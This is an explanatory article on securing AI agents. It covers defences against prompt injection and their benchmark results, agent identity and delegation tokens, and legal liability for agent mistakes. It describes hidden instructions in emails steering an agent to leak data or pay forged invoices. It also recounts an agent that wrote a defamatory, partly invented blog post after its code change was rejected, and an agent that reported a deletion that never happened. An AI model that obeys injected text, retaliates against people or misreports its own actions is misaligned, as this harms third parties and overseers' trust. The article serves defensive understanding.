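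In these tests, CaMeL protected GPT-4.1 very well but halved the number of tasks it completed. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced task completion by 13 points, and no attacks succeeded even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model tested. Much of the improvement Progent showed with GPT-4o would probably also disappear on this benchmark with a current model.

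Peters-Gill and colleagues also conclude that CaMeL tends to lower models' scores less as models improve, but the evidence is mixed. On a second benchmark, which uses industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5 points but Fable 5's by 21, a larger drop than for the much older GPT-4.1.

Most of the lost tasks fail because the planning model must write its program before it sees any data. If the printing firm's email says that the invoice is on a customer portal, and the program has no step for visiting portals, the task fails. An ordinary agent would read the email and go to the portal, which helps in this case but is dangerous if a criminal runs the portal.

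The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. If Dana's main agent inserts text from the invoice into a message to her mail agent, the mail agent's planner treats the whole message as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded with any of the five models, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, to 66.0%.

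Fides, a system from Microsoft, gives the planner more freedom. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. The planner works with trusted data directly and refers to the rest by name, as in "send attachment 1 to the accountant". When the next step depends on untrusted text, a separate model can read it and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

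In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested Fides on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent, 21 on Fides with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The result slightly overstates the protection, because they marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attacks used. Nobody could know in advance which kinds of data in Dana's mailbox would carry an attack.

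Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of ordinary tasks and Fides about 50%. The gap was wider in banking, where the unprotected agent completed 98.8% and Fides 52.5%. An ordinary agent with the same policy checks, but without Fides's way of hiding data, averaged about 42%. With o1, an early reasoning model, Fides's advantage over that agent doubled from 8 to 16 points.

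Costa and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attack. Zhou and Zhang object that a single "yes" can be enough when the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release. It can also be enough when Dana's agent asks whether the invoice has been approved. The system must also check whether the source is authorized to answer.

### Confining programs and network access

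Most of these designs work only if the agent can't bypass them. An agent with a shell often can, because it can start a program that opens its own internet connection. Confinement enforces the limits outside the agent, in the operating system, the browser or the network.

For the printing invoice, Dana could have one program open the attachment in a container, an isolated part of the computer, with access only to that file and no network connection. A second program, with access only to the payment service, could make the payment. Malicious code in the attachment would then be unable to read the customer list or send data over the network.

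Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that limit what an agent can do with its access. One, ceLLMate, intercepts the requests an agent's browser sends to websites. Another confines the processes of MCP servers. A third, ZTAC, works out which object a request refers to before allowing it, then checks that the operation reaches that same object. This would stop an agent from getting permission for a harmless file and then opening a different one.

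*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its harness, CapScope, sets the agent's maximum permissions before the agent reads any text in the repository, and helper agents can receive only some of those permissions. A malicious instruction in Dana's code therefore can't raise the maximum. But CapScope must predict which permissions the task needs before the agent reads the code, so it may leave out a necessary one.

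A confinement filter that checks only where an agent connects can't distinguish a payment of 280 euros from one of 2,800, or a supplier's account from a criminal's. Data can also leak through permitted destinations. For example, researchers got Claude Cowork to upload files through Anthropic's own API.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer who can't build all of these designs could instead give the agent fewer dangerous combinations of access. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

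Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but its third property includes any change an agent can make, so the rule also covers an agent that pays a forged invoice without leaking anything.

Dana's request also needs all three, because the agent reads an outsider's invoice, uses her mailbox and pays. She could split the work so that one session reads the mail but can't act, and another pays without reading any mail. But the second session needs the amount, and if the first passes it on in a free-text note, the invoice can still influence the payment. The same problem arises with a persistent agent's memory files. The split works only if the sessions exchange something as limited as a number, and that number may still be false.

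### When the mistaken action is a permitted one

None of these designs stops the payment for the undelivered brochures, because the supplier, account and amount are all correct and Dana asked for the payment.

| Design | Hidden instruction to email the customer list | Forged account number | Brochures that never arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | Blocked if the rules limit recipients | Blocked if the rules use Dana's supplier list | Paid |
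| MiniScope | Allowed once Dana permits sending | Paid | Paid |
| SUDP | Blocked unless Dana signs it | Paid unless Dana notices | Paid unless Dana remembers |
| Macaroons | Blocked if the mail token names the accountant | Blocked if the payment token names the right account | Paid |
| CaMeL or Fides | Blocked, with a policy check in Fides | Blocked if a policy rejects numbers from emails | Paid |
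| Confinement | Blocked only outside the permitted mail route | Paid | Paid |

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) argues that Progent and MiniScope may each permit a call even when the evidence behind it is out of date or can no longer be traced to its source. The paper proposes a further check on the whole task, which can block a call that the permission system has allowed. For Dana, that check would need a delivery record, which somebody at her firm would have to keep. It would also delay legitimate payments whenever a colleague forgot to log a delivery.

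Each "if" in the table is a choice between security and usefulness that somebody has to make in advance. A strict supplier list stops the forgery, but it also stops the first payment to any new supplier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure this loss of usefulness, and recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks. Without those measurements, we can't tell from Progent's 1.0% and Fides's zero which would serve Dana better.

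### What shipping products use

Commercial products mostly rely on coarser controls. When Zhu and colleagues surveyed them in late 2025, ChatGPT and Claude asked for a fixed set of permissions when the user first connected a service such as Gmail, and made later calls without further confirmation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk operations by itself and asked about high-risk ones, such as network access.

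Developers' frameworks have a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common ones and found that they let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but don't check by default whether each call is authorised. Progent has been connected to two such frameworks, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and to the coding agent OpenHands. Its code is public, so developers can use it, but a user like Dana won't find it in a settings menu.

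Products have adopted confinement more than other designs. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts network requests, Claude Cowork limits which sites the agent can reach, and OpenClaw has an optional sandbox. Companies can also use a newer method, an OAuth extension, to control which applications an agent may reach. According to Ganesan, company login providers have adopted the extension, and MCP uses it too. However, the extension depends on the user's login session and gives the service no evidence of how the agent's keys are protected.

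Dana could already restrict her agent a fair amount. She could turn on the sandbox, give the agent read-only access to her mail, and have a small program check each payment against a list of suppliers before it reaches the payment service. She would have to write or commission that program and keep the list up to date.

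## Can an agent's action be traced to the person behind it?

At 09:40 on Friday, Dana's agent used her email address to send a customer a delivery date. Suppose the date was wrong and the customer complains. To find out what happened, Dana needs a record of which agent sent the message, whom it acted for, which grant it used and what effect the action had. Many logs contain only part of this.

### Two log lines for one email

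If the agent uses Dana's password or session cookie, it impersonates her. Her mail service might then keep a line like this invented one:

```
09:40:12  user=dana  action=send  to=customer-31  result=accepted
```

The service would have written exactly the same line if Dana had sent the email herself. If the agent has its own identity and acts for her by delegation, the line could look like this:

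```
09:40:12  user=dana  agent=agent-17  grant=G-218  scope=mail.send
          action=send  to=customer-31  message=M-5531  result=accepted
```

Now Dana can see that the agent sent the message, and the grant number leads to a record of when she gave the permission and what it covers. She would still have to look up M-5531 to find the promised date and check whether the email arrived, because "accepted" means only that the mail service took the message.

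The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) calls credential sharing between people and agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems. It includes contributors' reports that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms have assistants reading confidential files under a partner's login. These are anecdotes without numbers, from people who develop identity standards. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites supporting survey evidence from a Cloud Security Alliance note: 68% of organisations could not reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. The note draws on vendor-sponsored surveys.

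The OpenID Foundation group wants logs to include who issued the agent's credential, which agent received it, and which person or other agent it came from. It also wants them to include what the credential allowed and at which service, when it was valid, how each handover narrowed it, and whether the service finally accepted the request. These records cover the agent, the user and the grant well, but to show what the action did, Dana would also need something like the bank's confirmation of a payment.

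A log on the agent's own machine is weak evidence, because an OpenClaw agent can edit the files in its workspace, and Ash reported a deletion that had not happened. Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity company Hydden, argues in Stojan's article for a record that programs can only add to and that the agent cannot reach. The mail service's log is already out of the agent's reach, without any effort from Dana.

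Even a well-kept log may not identify the agent precisely enough. Two agents running the same software on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, and the OpenID Foundation group notes that current identity systems cannot represent this. Dana's agent rewrites parts of its memory every night, so "agent-17" on Monday differs slightly from the agent that wrote to the customer on Friday. To reconstruct the Friday email, she would need the version of the files that the model read that morning.

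The "user" field can be ambiguous too. If an agent serves a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions, OAuth has no rule for whose permissions apply, because it assumes that one person grants access to one application.

### How token exchange records the agent

OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard also known as RFC 8693, gives a mail service the information it needs to write the second log line. It lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular service. For Dana's email, the exchange could work like this:

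1. The harness holds a token that represents Dana and another that identifies the agent.
2. It sends both to the authorization server and asks for a token for the mail service.
3. The server checks both tokens and its own rules on whether this agent may act for Dana.
4. It issues a new token, which can have a narrower scope than the one that represents Dana.

The main part of the new token might contain these fields:

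```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-17" }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the token carries, "aud" (audience) the service that should accept it, and "act" (actor) the program using that authority. A real token also has an expiry time, and the authorization server signs the token so that the agent cannot change the fields unnoticed.

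If Dana's agent passes the job to a helper, the helper's token can contain both agents:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-4",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, the mail service must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor. The inner entry is only a record, so a service should not use distrust of agent-17 as a reason to refuse helper-4.

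The standard doesn't guarantee this record. It also permits impersonation, in which the server issues a token with Dana's name and no "act" field. And if agent-17 hands its own token to the helper without an exchange, the log will attribute the helper's email to agent-17. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (Kalyanasundaram, 2026), a workshop paper from the identity software company WSO2, adds that each exchange narrows authority by only one step, and that tracking the total authority in a long chain is still an unsolved problem.

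### The three tokens of South and colleagues

The mail service can learn an agent's name from the "act" field, but not what kind of agent it is or what the user asked it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposes three linked tokens to supply the missing information.

- The user's ID token is the one that many websites already receive when someone logs in through Google or a similar provider. It identifies Dana.
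- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities and limits, and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token states that this agent may act for Dana. She signs it, and it contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash, a short code computed from the token's contents. It should also contain an expiry time or a way to check for revocation, and it can include the agent's goal, its limits and an address for audit records.

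Dana would log in with the provider and register her agent there, or the company that supplies the agent could register it for her automatically. She would then sign the delegation token. A service that trusts the provider could check all three tokens and confirm that they belong together before it lets the agent in.

The description of the agent's limits can prevent mistakes as well as help trace them. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. If the login had included a description of this limit, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

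Parts of the scheme existed before 2025, and others have advanced since.

| What the scheme needs | Status |
| --- | --- |
| A token that identifies the user | An established standard, OpenID Connect |
| A token that identifies both user and agent | A standard since 2020, token exchange |
| A record that survives a long chain of agents | A draft called transaction tokens, not yet widely implemented in March 2026 |
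| A verifiable identity for the agent | A 2026 internet draft, and signed "Agent Cards" in the Agent2Agent protocol |
| Credentials that a service can check without contacting the issuer | A web standard since May 2025, Verifiable Credentials 2.0, with use for agents only beginning |

The delegation token that the user signs is the most original part of the proposal, and none of these standards defines it. Ganesan's mandate is a similar idea, but nobody has fully built it. Products have adopted some of the other parts. Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find and call each other, and an Agent Card is a file that lists an agent's identity, abilities and login requirements. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that six support Agent2Agent, all of them platforms for businesses.

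All these designs need someone to maintain the link between an agent's identifier and a person. A company can do this with a simple register. Kalyanasundaram recommends recording a liable owner for every agent, so that an administrator can list all of one team's agents.

Companies usually have no shared register. One alternative is a decentralised identifier, which anyone can create from a cryptographic key without applying to a central office. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a central office suits agents badly because they can be copied and retired at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust each other. But from the key alone, a service can learn only that the same holder has returned. To connect that holder to a person, the service needs a credential that names the owner and is signed by an organisation it trusts.

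### An agent whose operator was unknown

A case from February 2026 shows how difficult it is to trace an agent to its operator on the open internet, where operators need not register with anyone. Scott Shambaugh describes it in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. A GitHub account under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a code change. Shambaugh closed the proposal as routine because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands the change.

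The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and it presented invented details as facts. Shambaugh worried that an employer's AI system might later find the post and believe it.

He could learn a fair amount about the agent from public evidence. Willison (2026) noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. The account's GitHub activity was more informative. According to the third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether someone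 had told the software to attack him.

None of this identified the operator. Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable" and asked its operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished. To prove ownership, the operator was to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the account could post it, so the test would expose false claims without revealing the operator's identity.

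The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to the operator's statement, reproduced in the fourth part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts to protect the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that its writer controlled the blog, but nobody outside could verify the rest.

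| Question | What the public evidence established |
| --- | --- |
| Which agent acted? | The account, and very probably OpenClaw, but not which model wrote the post |
| For whom? | Someone who controlled the account and never gave a name |
| Under which grant? | Only the operator's own description of the instructions |
| With what effect? | A published post that anyone could read |

NIST recommends giving an agent its own accounts and linking them to a person. This agent had its own accounts, but they weren't linked to a person. The separate accounts made it easy to distinguish the agent from its operator, but they also helped to hide the operator.

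The operator may have been traceable. GitHub and the model providers probably had contact details, payment records or network addresses that could have identified the person. Shambaugh says he found clues to the person's location and background, which he kept private to avoid a witch hunt. A court or the police might have got further. But Shambaugh had no access to the companies' records, and someone who has just become the subject of a false post needs an answer within hours.

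### How many agents identify themselves?

The only available figure for traffic seems to come from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. According to Stojan, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose classified as legitimate in its report for the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. That figure groups agents that give their name without proof with those that give no name, and it leaves out any agents that Arkose mistook for people.

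*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an independent review of 30 products, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses, which a website can use to check where a request came from. Six presented themselves as the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests, and websites can check each signature against a key that OpenAI has published.

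Even a valid signature from ChatGPT Agent proves only that the request came from OpenAI's product. To find the user, someone would have to ask OpenAI. A website can also recognise some agents that don't identify themselves, but this too identifies the software and not the person behind it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes agents by the timing of their requests, details of their encrypted connections and the way they operate a page. The agent tool Browser Use, for example, sent combinations of browser headers that break the rules real browsers follow.

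*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found in November that honest agents have a reason not to identify themselves. The researchers requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites under different names, changing nothing else about the requests.

| Name given | Share of sites that refused |
| --- | --- |
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
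| Various AI agents and crawlers | 18–28% |

Twenty-one percent of sites refused requests from ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it fetches a page for a user, and another 5% sent a different page. About 88% of refusals of such fetchers did not appear in robots.txt, the file in which a website publishes its rules for automated visitors, so an agent's developer could not have predicted them.

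Some of these refusals were justified, because the researchers were not OpenAI and the sites may have detected the false name. When the researchers sent Anthropic's real page fetcher to sites that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77% of those pages. So most of these sites were refusing an unproven name rather than the agent itself. Dana's OpenClaw agent, like the imitation, has no published address range and no well-known company to vouch for it. It gets fewer pages if it calls itself an AI agent than if it pretends to be Firefox.

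### Should every agent carry an identifier?

Shambaugh's experience led him to call for rules that make agents identifiable and their owners traceable, and require platforms to enforce them. His proposal faces serious objections, some from people who design such systems.

If every agent logs in through one provider, that provider can see which services each agent uses and when. From Dana's agent, the provider would learn which bank and suppliers she uses and when she works. South and colleagues acknowledge that their design creates this surveillance risk. One remedy is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, so the services cannot combine their records. Another is to have the agent carry a credential and show it directly to each service, so the issuer does not learn where it is used. Dana's agent could then prove to a shop that it has a responsible owner without revealing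 her name.

These remedies conflict with tracing to some extent. If the shop doesn't know Dana's name, another organisation must be able to connect the pseudonym to her after an incident, which makes that organisation an attractive target for thieves and governments. Revocation also becomes harder. Kalyanasundaram points out that if the issuer isn't involved when the agent shows its credential, it can't stop the agent at that moment, so the service has to check a published list of withdrawn credentials.

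Small developers could lose access to websites. A large company can publish its network addresses and persuade websites to admit its agents, but a hobbyist can't. The OpenID Foundation group replies that small teams, households and single developers could run a minimal version, with signed software, short-lived credentials and a short list of trusted authorities. That makes the technology practical for small developers, but websites don't have to accept it. If a few large websites and network companies choose the trusted authorities, a hobbyist may meet every technical requirement and still be refused.

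Identifiers can also make a theft more harmful. If someone steals the key that Dana's agent uses, the logs will show her agent acting for her under a valid grant, and she will have to prove otherwise. Without identifiers, investigators would at least recognize that the actor was unknown. Short-lived credentials and keys locked in hardware reduce this danger.

Ramil and colleagues consider a different attack, in which someone takes over the organisation that certifies agents and has it vouch for an agent with a malicious model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with its registered profile, a check that doesn't depend on the certifying organisation. This could raise false alarms when an honest user changes models often or an agent edits its own instructions, both of which are normal with OpenClaw.

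The most difficult objection is that people who intend harm won't register. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but those agents can pretend to be people, as six of the products in the index in effect already do. Websites might then ask visitors to prove they are human, and South and colleagues suggest credentials that do this without revealing a name. But everyone would need a credential to do things that now require none, and much of the burden of identifying agents would fall on people who don't use them.

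The case for identifiers is therefore much stronger where a service already knows its customers. Dana's bank has her name, so an agent token adds information about the agent with little loss of privacy. On a public forum, the same requirement could end anonymous participation. Rules that apply only to consequential actions, such as payments, contracts and changes to widely used software, would avoid much of the conflict with anonymity. But they would not have covered the attack on Shambaugh, because it was a blog post.

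### Why a perfect record doesn't settle who is at fault

Suppose Dana's mail service keeps the better log line and nobody has tampered with it. It proves that agent-17 sent the customer the wrong delivery date for Dana, under a grant that allowed it to send mail. The same line is compatible with all of these explanations:

- Dana wrote "the 14th" and meant the following month.
- An employee had entered the wrong date in the calendar.
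- The model confused two orders.
- OpenClaw compressed a long conversation and lost Dana's correction.
- An outsider's email contained a false date and an instruction to use it.

To choose between them, Dana needs the text the model received, its instructions at the time and her own message. A log of credentials contains none of these. Keeping these records would help her but would also create a large store of private correspondence.

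Even if she finds the cause, she has to decide who should have prevented the mistake. If compression deleted her correction, it matters whether OpenClaw's developers had warned users about this, whether Dana knew, and whether a careful person would have let an agent promise dates without a check. The answers can differ between two cases with identical logs.

Shambaugh faced the same problem when he tried to explain the attack on him. In the fourth part of The Shamblog's account, he estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, though he gives detailed evidence for each, and knowing the operator's name would not have changed them much.

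The first possibility also covers two different kinds of fault. The operator may have written the combative lines in the agent's personality file, such as "Don't stand down", or the agent may have added them while editing the file itself. The operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared. In either case, the operator could bear a good deal of the blame for the post without having ordered it, because they had told the agent to answer comments without asking, supervised it very little and left it running for six days after the attack.

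Sometimes people dispute who is liable for an action even when they agree on where it came from. According to South and colleagues, Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not liable for wrong information that a chatbot on its website had given a customer.

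## Who is legally answerable for what an agent does?

Dana's agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so anyone it harms has to claim against a person or a company. That could be the user, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent into use), the developers of the harness, the provider of the model, or any attacker. Dana is the user and her firm is the deployer. If the firm is a company legally separate from her, it normally owes the compensation, though she may also be liable for her own carelessness.

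Suppose the agent makes three mistakes. Dana asks for 100 presentation folders, and the agent orders 1,000. It emails one client's confidential file to another client. It falsely tells a dozen customers that a supplier forges invoices. The table gives the likely outcomes under US law, the source of most of the relevant rules and cases.

| Who might answer | Unwanted order | Leaked client file | False accusation |
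| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dana or her firm | Usually has to pay the supplier | Liable under the client contract, or for carelessness | Liable if careless |
| Harness developer | Rarely liable | Possibly liable if a defect caused the leak | Rarely liable |
| Model provider | Rarely liable | Possibly liable if a defect caused the leak | Possibly liable, but hard to prove |
| Attacker, if there was one | Liable for fraud | Liable | Liable |

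An attacker is the most obvious person to blame, but victims often can't find him, or he can't pay. Most claims will start with Dana's firm, because the supplier, the clients and the customers know its name.

### Why agency law fits only in part

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under her control. Both must agree to this arrangement. The agent can then make contracts that bind the principal, and owes her loyalty and care. If Dana's human bookkeeper ignored her instructions and ordered ten times too many folders, Dana might have to pay the supplier, but she could claim the loss from the bookkeeper.

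Software can bind Dana in much the same way, but it can't consent, owes her no duties and has no money to repay her. US law therefore generally treats it as her tool. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, notes that lawyers are debating whether agency law and its duties of loyalty should apply to AI agents that buy things. Those duties would have to fall on the company behind the software, since the software can't owe them.

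Agency law also covers people who exceed their permission. Under apparent authority, a principal is bound if her own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. The agent's own claims aren't enough. Dana isn't bound just because her bookkeeper says he may spend 50,000 euros, but she may well be if she has always paid for his large orders.

This distinction is hard to apply when an agent impersonates its user. Everything Dana's agent writes comes from her address, so the supplier can't separate her conduct from the agent's claims. If the agent had its own address and a credential showing its spending limit, the supplier would have reason to know when an order exceeded that limit. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends protocols that show third parties the limits of an agent's authority. Such a protocol could protect Dana legally as well as technically.

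### An order for a thousand folders

If Dana's firm and the supplier are both in Massachusetts, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The act covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Dana's agent easily fits that definition.

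Section 14 of the Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. It also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses the same wording. Dana therefore can't escape the order just because nobody at her firm approved it. The drafters reasoned that the intention to contract comes from programming and using the machine. Their example was a computer set to order goods when stock reached certain levels. Dana's agent has far more freedom than that, but the Act makes no exception for programs that choose their own steps.

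Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract, and most reasons for cancelling it, to ordinary contract law. Section 10 adds some rules for errors in electronic messages:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel when the procedure would have caught the error.
- A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return any goods as reasonably instructed, and not have benefited from them.
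- All other errors fall under the general law of mistake and the parties' contract.

The second rule covers errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. Dana could use it if she typed 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's ordering program and the program showed her no confirmation screen. She can't use it here because her own agent made the error, and the drafters' comments specifically exclude errors by an electronic agent. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more broadly than its text, as a way for people to avoid purchases made by their own agents.

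The first rule would help her more, and she could prepare for it by agreeing on a procedure with her supplier, which can be as simple as a phone call. If the supplier has promised to ring before accepting any order above 200 folders and forgets, she has a good argument for cancelling. But section 10 concerns errors in transmission. An agent that turns "100" into "1,000" resembles the drafters' example, in which a buyer's system alters the number in an order. If the agent orders 1,000 because the unit price was lower, there is no transmission error, so the rule probably wouldn't apply.

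Dana's remaining argument is that the order was a mistake. When only one side was mistaken, US courts generally let that side cancel if the mistake was serious, it didn't bear the risk, and either the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be grossly unfair. A supplier who has sold Dana 100 folders every year might have reason to question an order for 1,000, but a new supplier would not. Either supplier could argue that Dana accepted the risk when she let software place orders without a check.

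The case is harder if a hidden instruction in an email makes Dana's agent place an order, because the order really does come from her tool, running as she configured it. If a criminal stole her password and ordered from his own computer, she could show that the order was a forgery. The Act attributes a tool's actions to the person using it and has no separate rule for a tool that an outsider has manipulated. Between two innocent parties, a court might well leave the loss with Dana because she connected the agent to her mail.

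A user can also be liable for what her agent tells customers, and the early case on this involved a simple chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's website chatbot told him he could claim its bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada negligent for giving him wrong information and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

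The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on the customer's reasonable reliance on the airline's website. But its reasoning applies easily to the wrong delivery date that Dana's agent emailed from her address. A customer who turned away another supplier because of that email would have a stronger complaint than one who could see that the date was impossible.

### A client file in the wrong inbox

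The client whose file leaked probably has a contract with Dana's firm that promises confidentiality. Breaking that promise is generally a breach of contract, however careful the firm was. Without such a promise, the client would have to prove negligence, meaning that Dana failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

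US lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm that it removes and L the size of the loss. Suppose a leak would cost 50,000 euros, and limiting the agent to approved recipients would cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution is then worth 0.008 × 50,000 = 400 euros a year.

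On this test, Dana is careless if the harness has a setting for this, using it would cost her 100 euros' worth of time a year, and she leaves it off. She isn't careless if she would have to commission a program at 2,000 euros a year. Courts don't usually make such calculations, and nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows that what counts as careful depends on the products available. As safer settings become common, a user who ignores them will find it harder to defend herself.

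Dana's firm could try to recover its loss from the company whose product failed. Product liability law makes manufacturers answer for defective products, and a client might also use it to sue that company directly. But in the US, courts disagree about whether software is a product, and many states exclude purely financial losses. The firm would also have to show which component was defective. If OpenClaw removed the instruction to keep the file private when it compressed a long conversation, the fault lies in the harness. If the model confused two clients with similar names, the firm would have a better claim against the model's provider. The harness's developer and the model's provider can each blame the other, and both can blame the broad access Dana granted.

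The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to put the rules into national law. A manufacturer can be liable without proof of carelessness, and courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by updates they control.

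The directive would nevertheless do little about the three wrongs. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for professional purposes. An unwanted order causes a purely financial loss, a leak discloses a file without destroying it, and a false accusation damages a reputation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover OpenClaw, though a company that builds the software into a commercial product can still be liable. The directive is most likely to help a private user whose commercial agent deletes personal files such as family photographs.

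### A false accusation against a supplier

The supplier whom the agent accused of forgery could sue for defamation. It would have to show that the accusation was a false statement of fact, was communicated to others and harmed its reputation. In the US, it would also have to show fault, which usually means at least carelessness when the plaintiff is a private business.

Dana didn't write the accusation or know about it, so the dispute would be about her earlier decision to let an agent email customers about other people without review. Her instructions would be important evidence. An order to "chase suppliers hard and tell customers who is to blame for delays" is more likely to lead to this sort of message than "send delivery dates". If she left the agent running for days afterwards, as the operator in the Shambaugh case did, she would also struggle to show that she had been careful.

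The provider's model wrote the accusation, but the supplier would struggle to prove that the provider was at fault for a sentence the provider never saw. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an early US decision, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false answer from ChatGPT. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and OpenAI warned users about mistakes. Dana's customers would have no such warning and more reason to believe the accusation, because it would arrive in an ordinary email from someone they trust, with no sign that a model wrote it. This makes the accusation more damaging than a chatbot's answer, but it strengthens the claim against Dana more than the claim against the provider.

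If an outsider had posed as Dana and told the agent to send the accusation, as a researcher did with Ash, the outsider would be liable for it. The supplier could still argue that Dana should have used an agent that checked who was giving it orders.

### What the terms of service change

The contracts between Dana and the companies whose software she uses can change which of them bears a loss. The Future of Privacy Forum describes terms in which providers disclaim responsibility for purchases between their users and merchants. OpenClaw was released under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability. Under terms like these, Dana may have to bear a loss even if she can prove that the software caused it.

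According to the Future of Privacy Forum, courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user, because contract law has a rule against grossly unfair terms. Companies also can't use a contract to remove section 10's protection for people who make errors when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, which gives sellers a reason to include confirmation screens.

The provider's terms also bind only those who accept them. Dana's client never did, so the terms don't stop the client from suing Dana or the provider. They mainly determine whether Dana can recover the cost from the provider.

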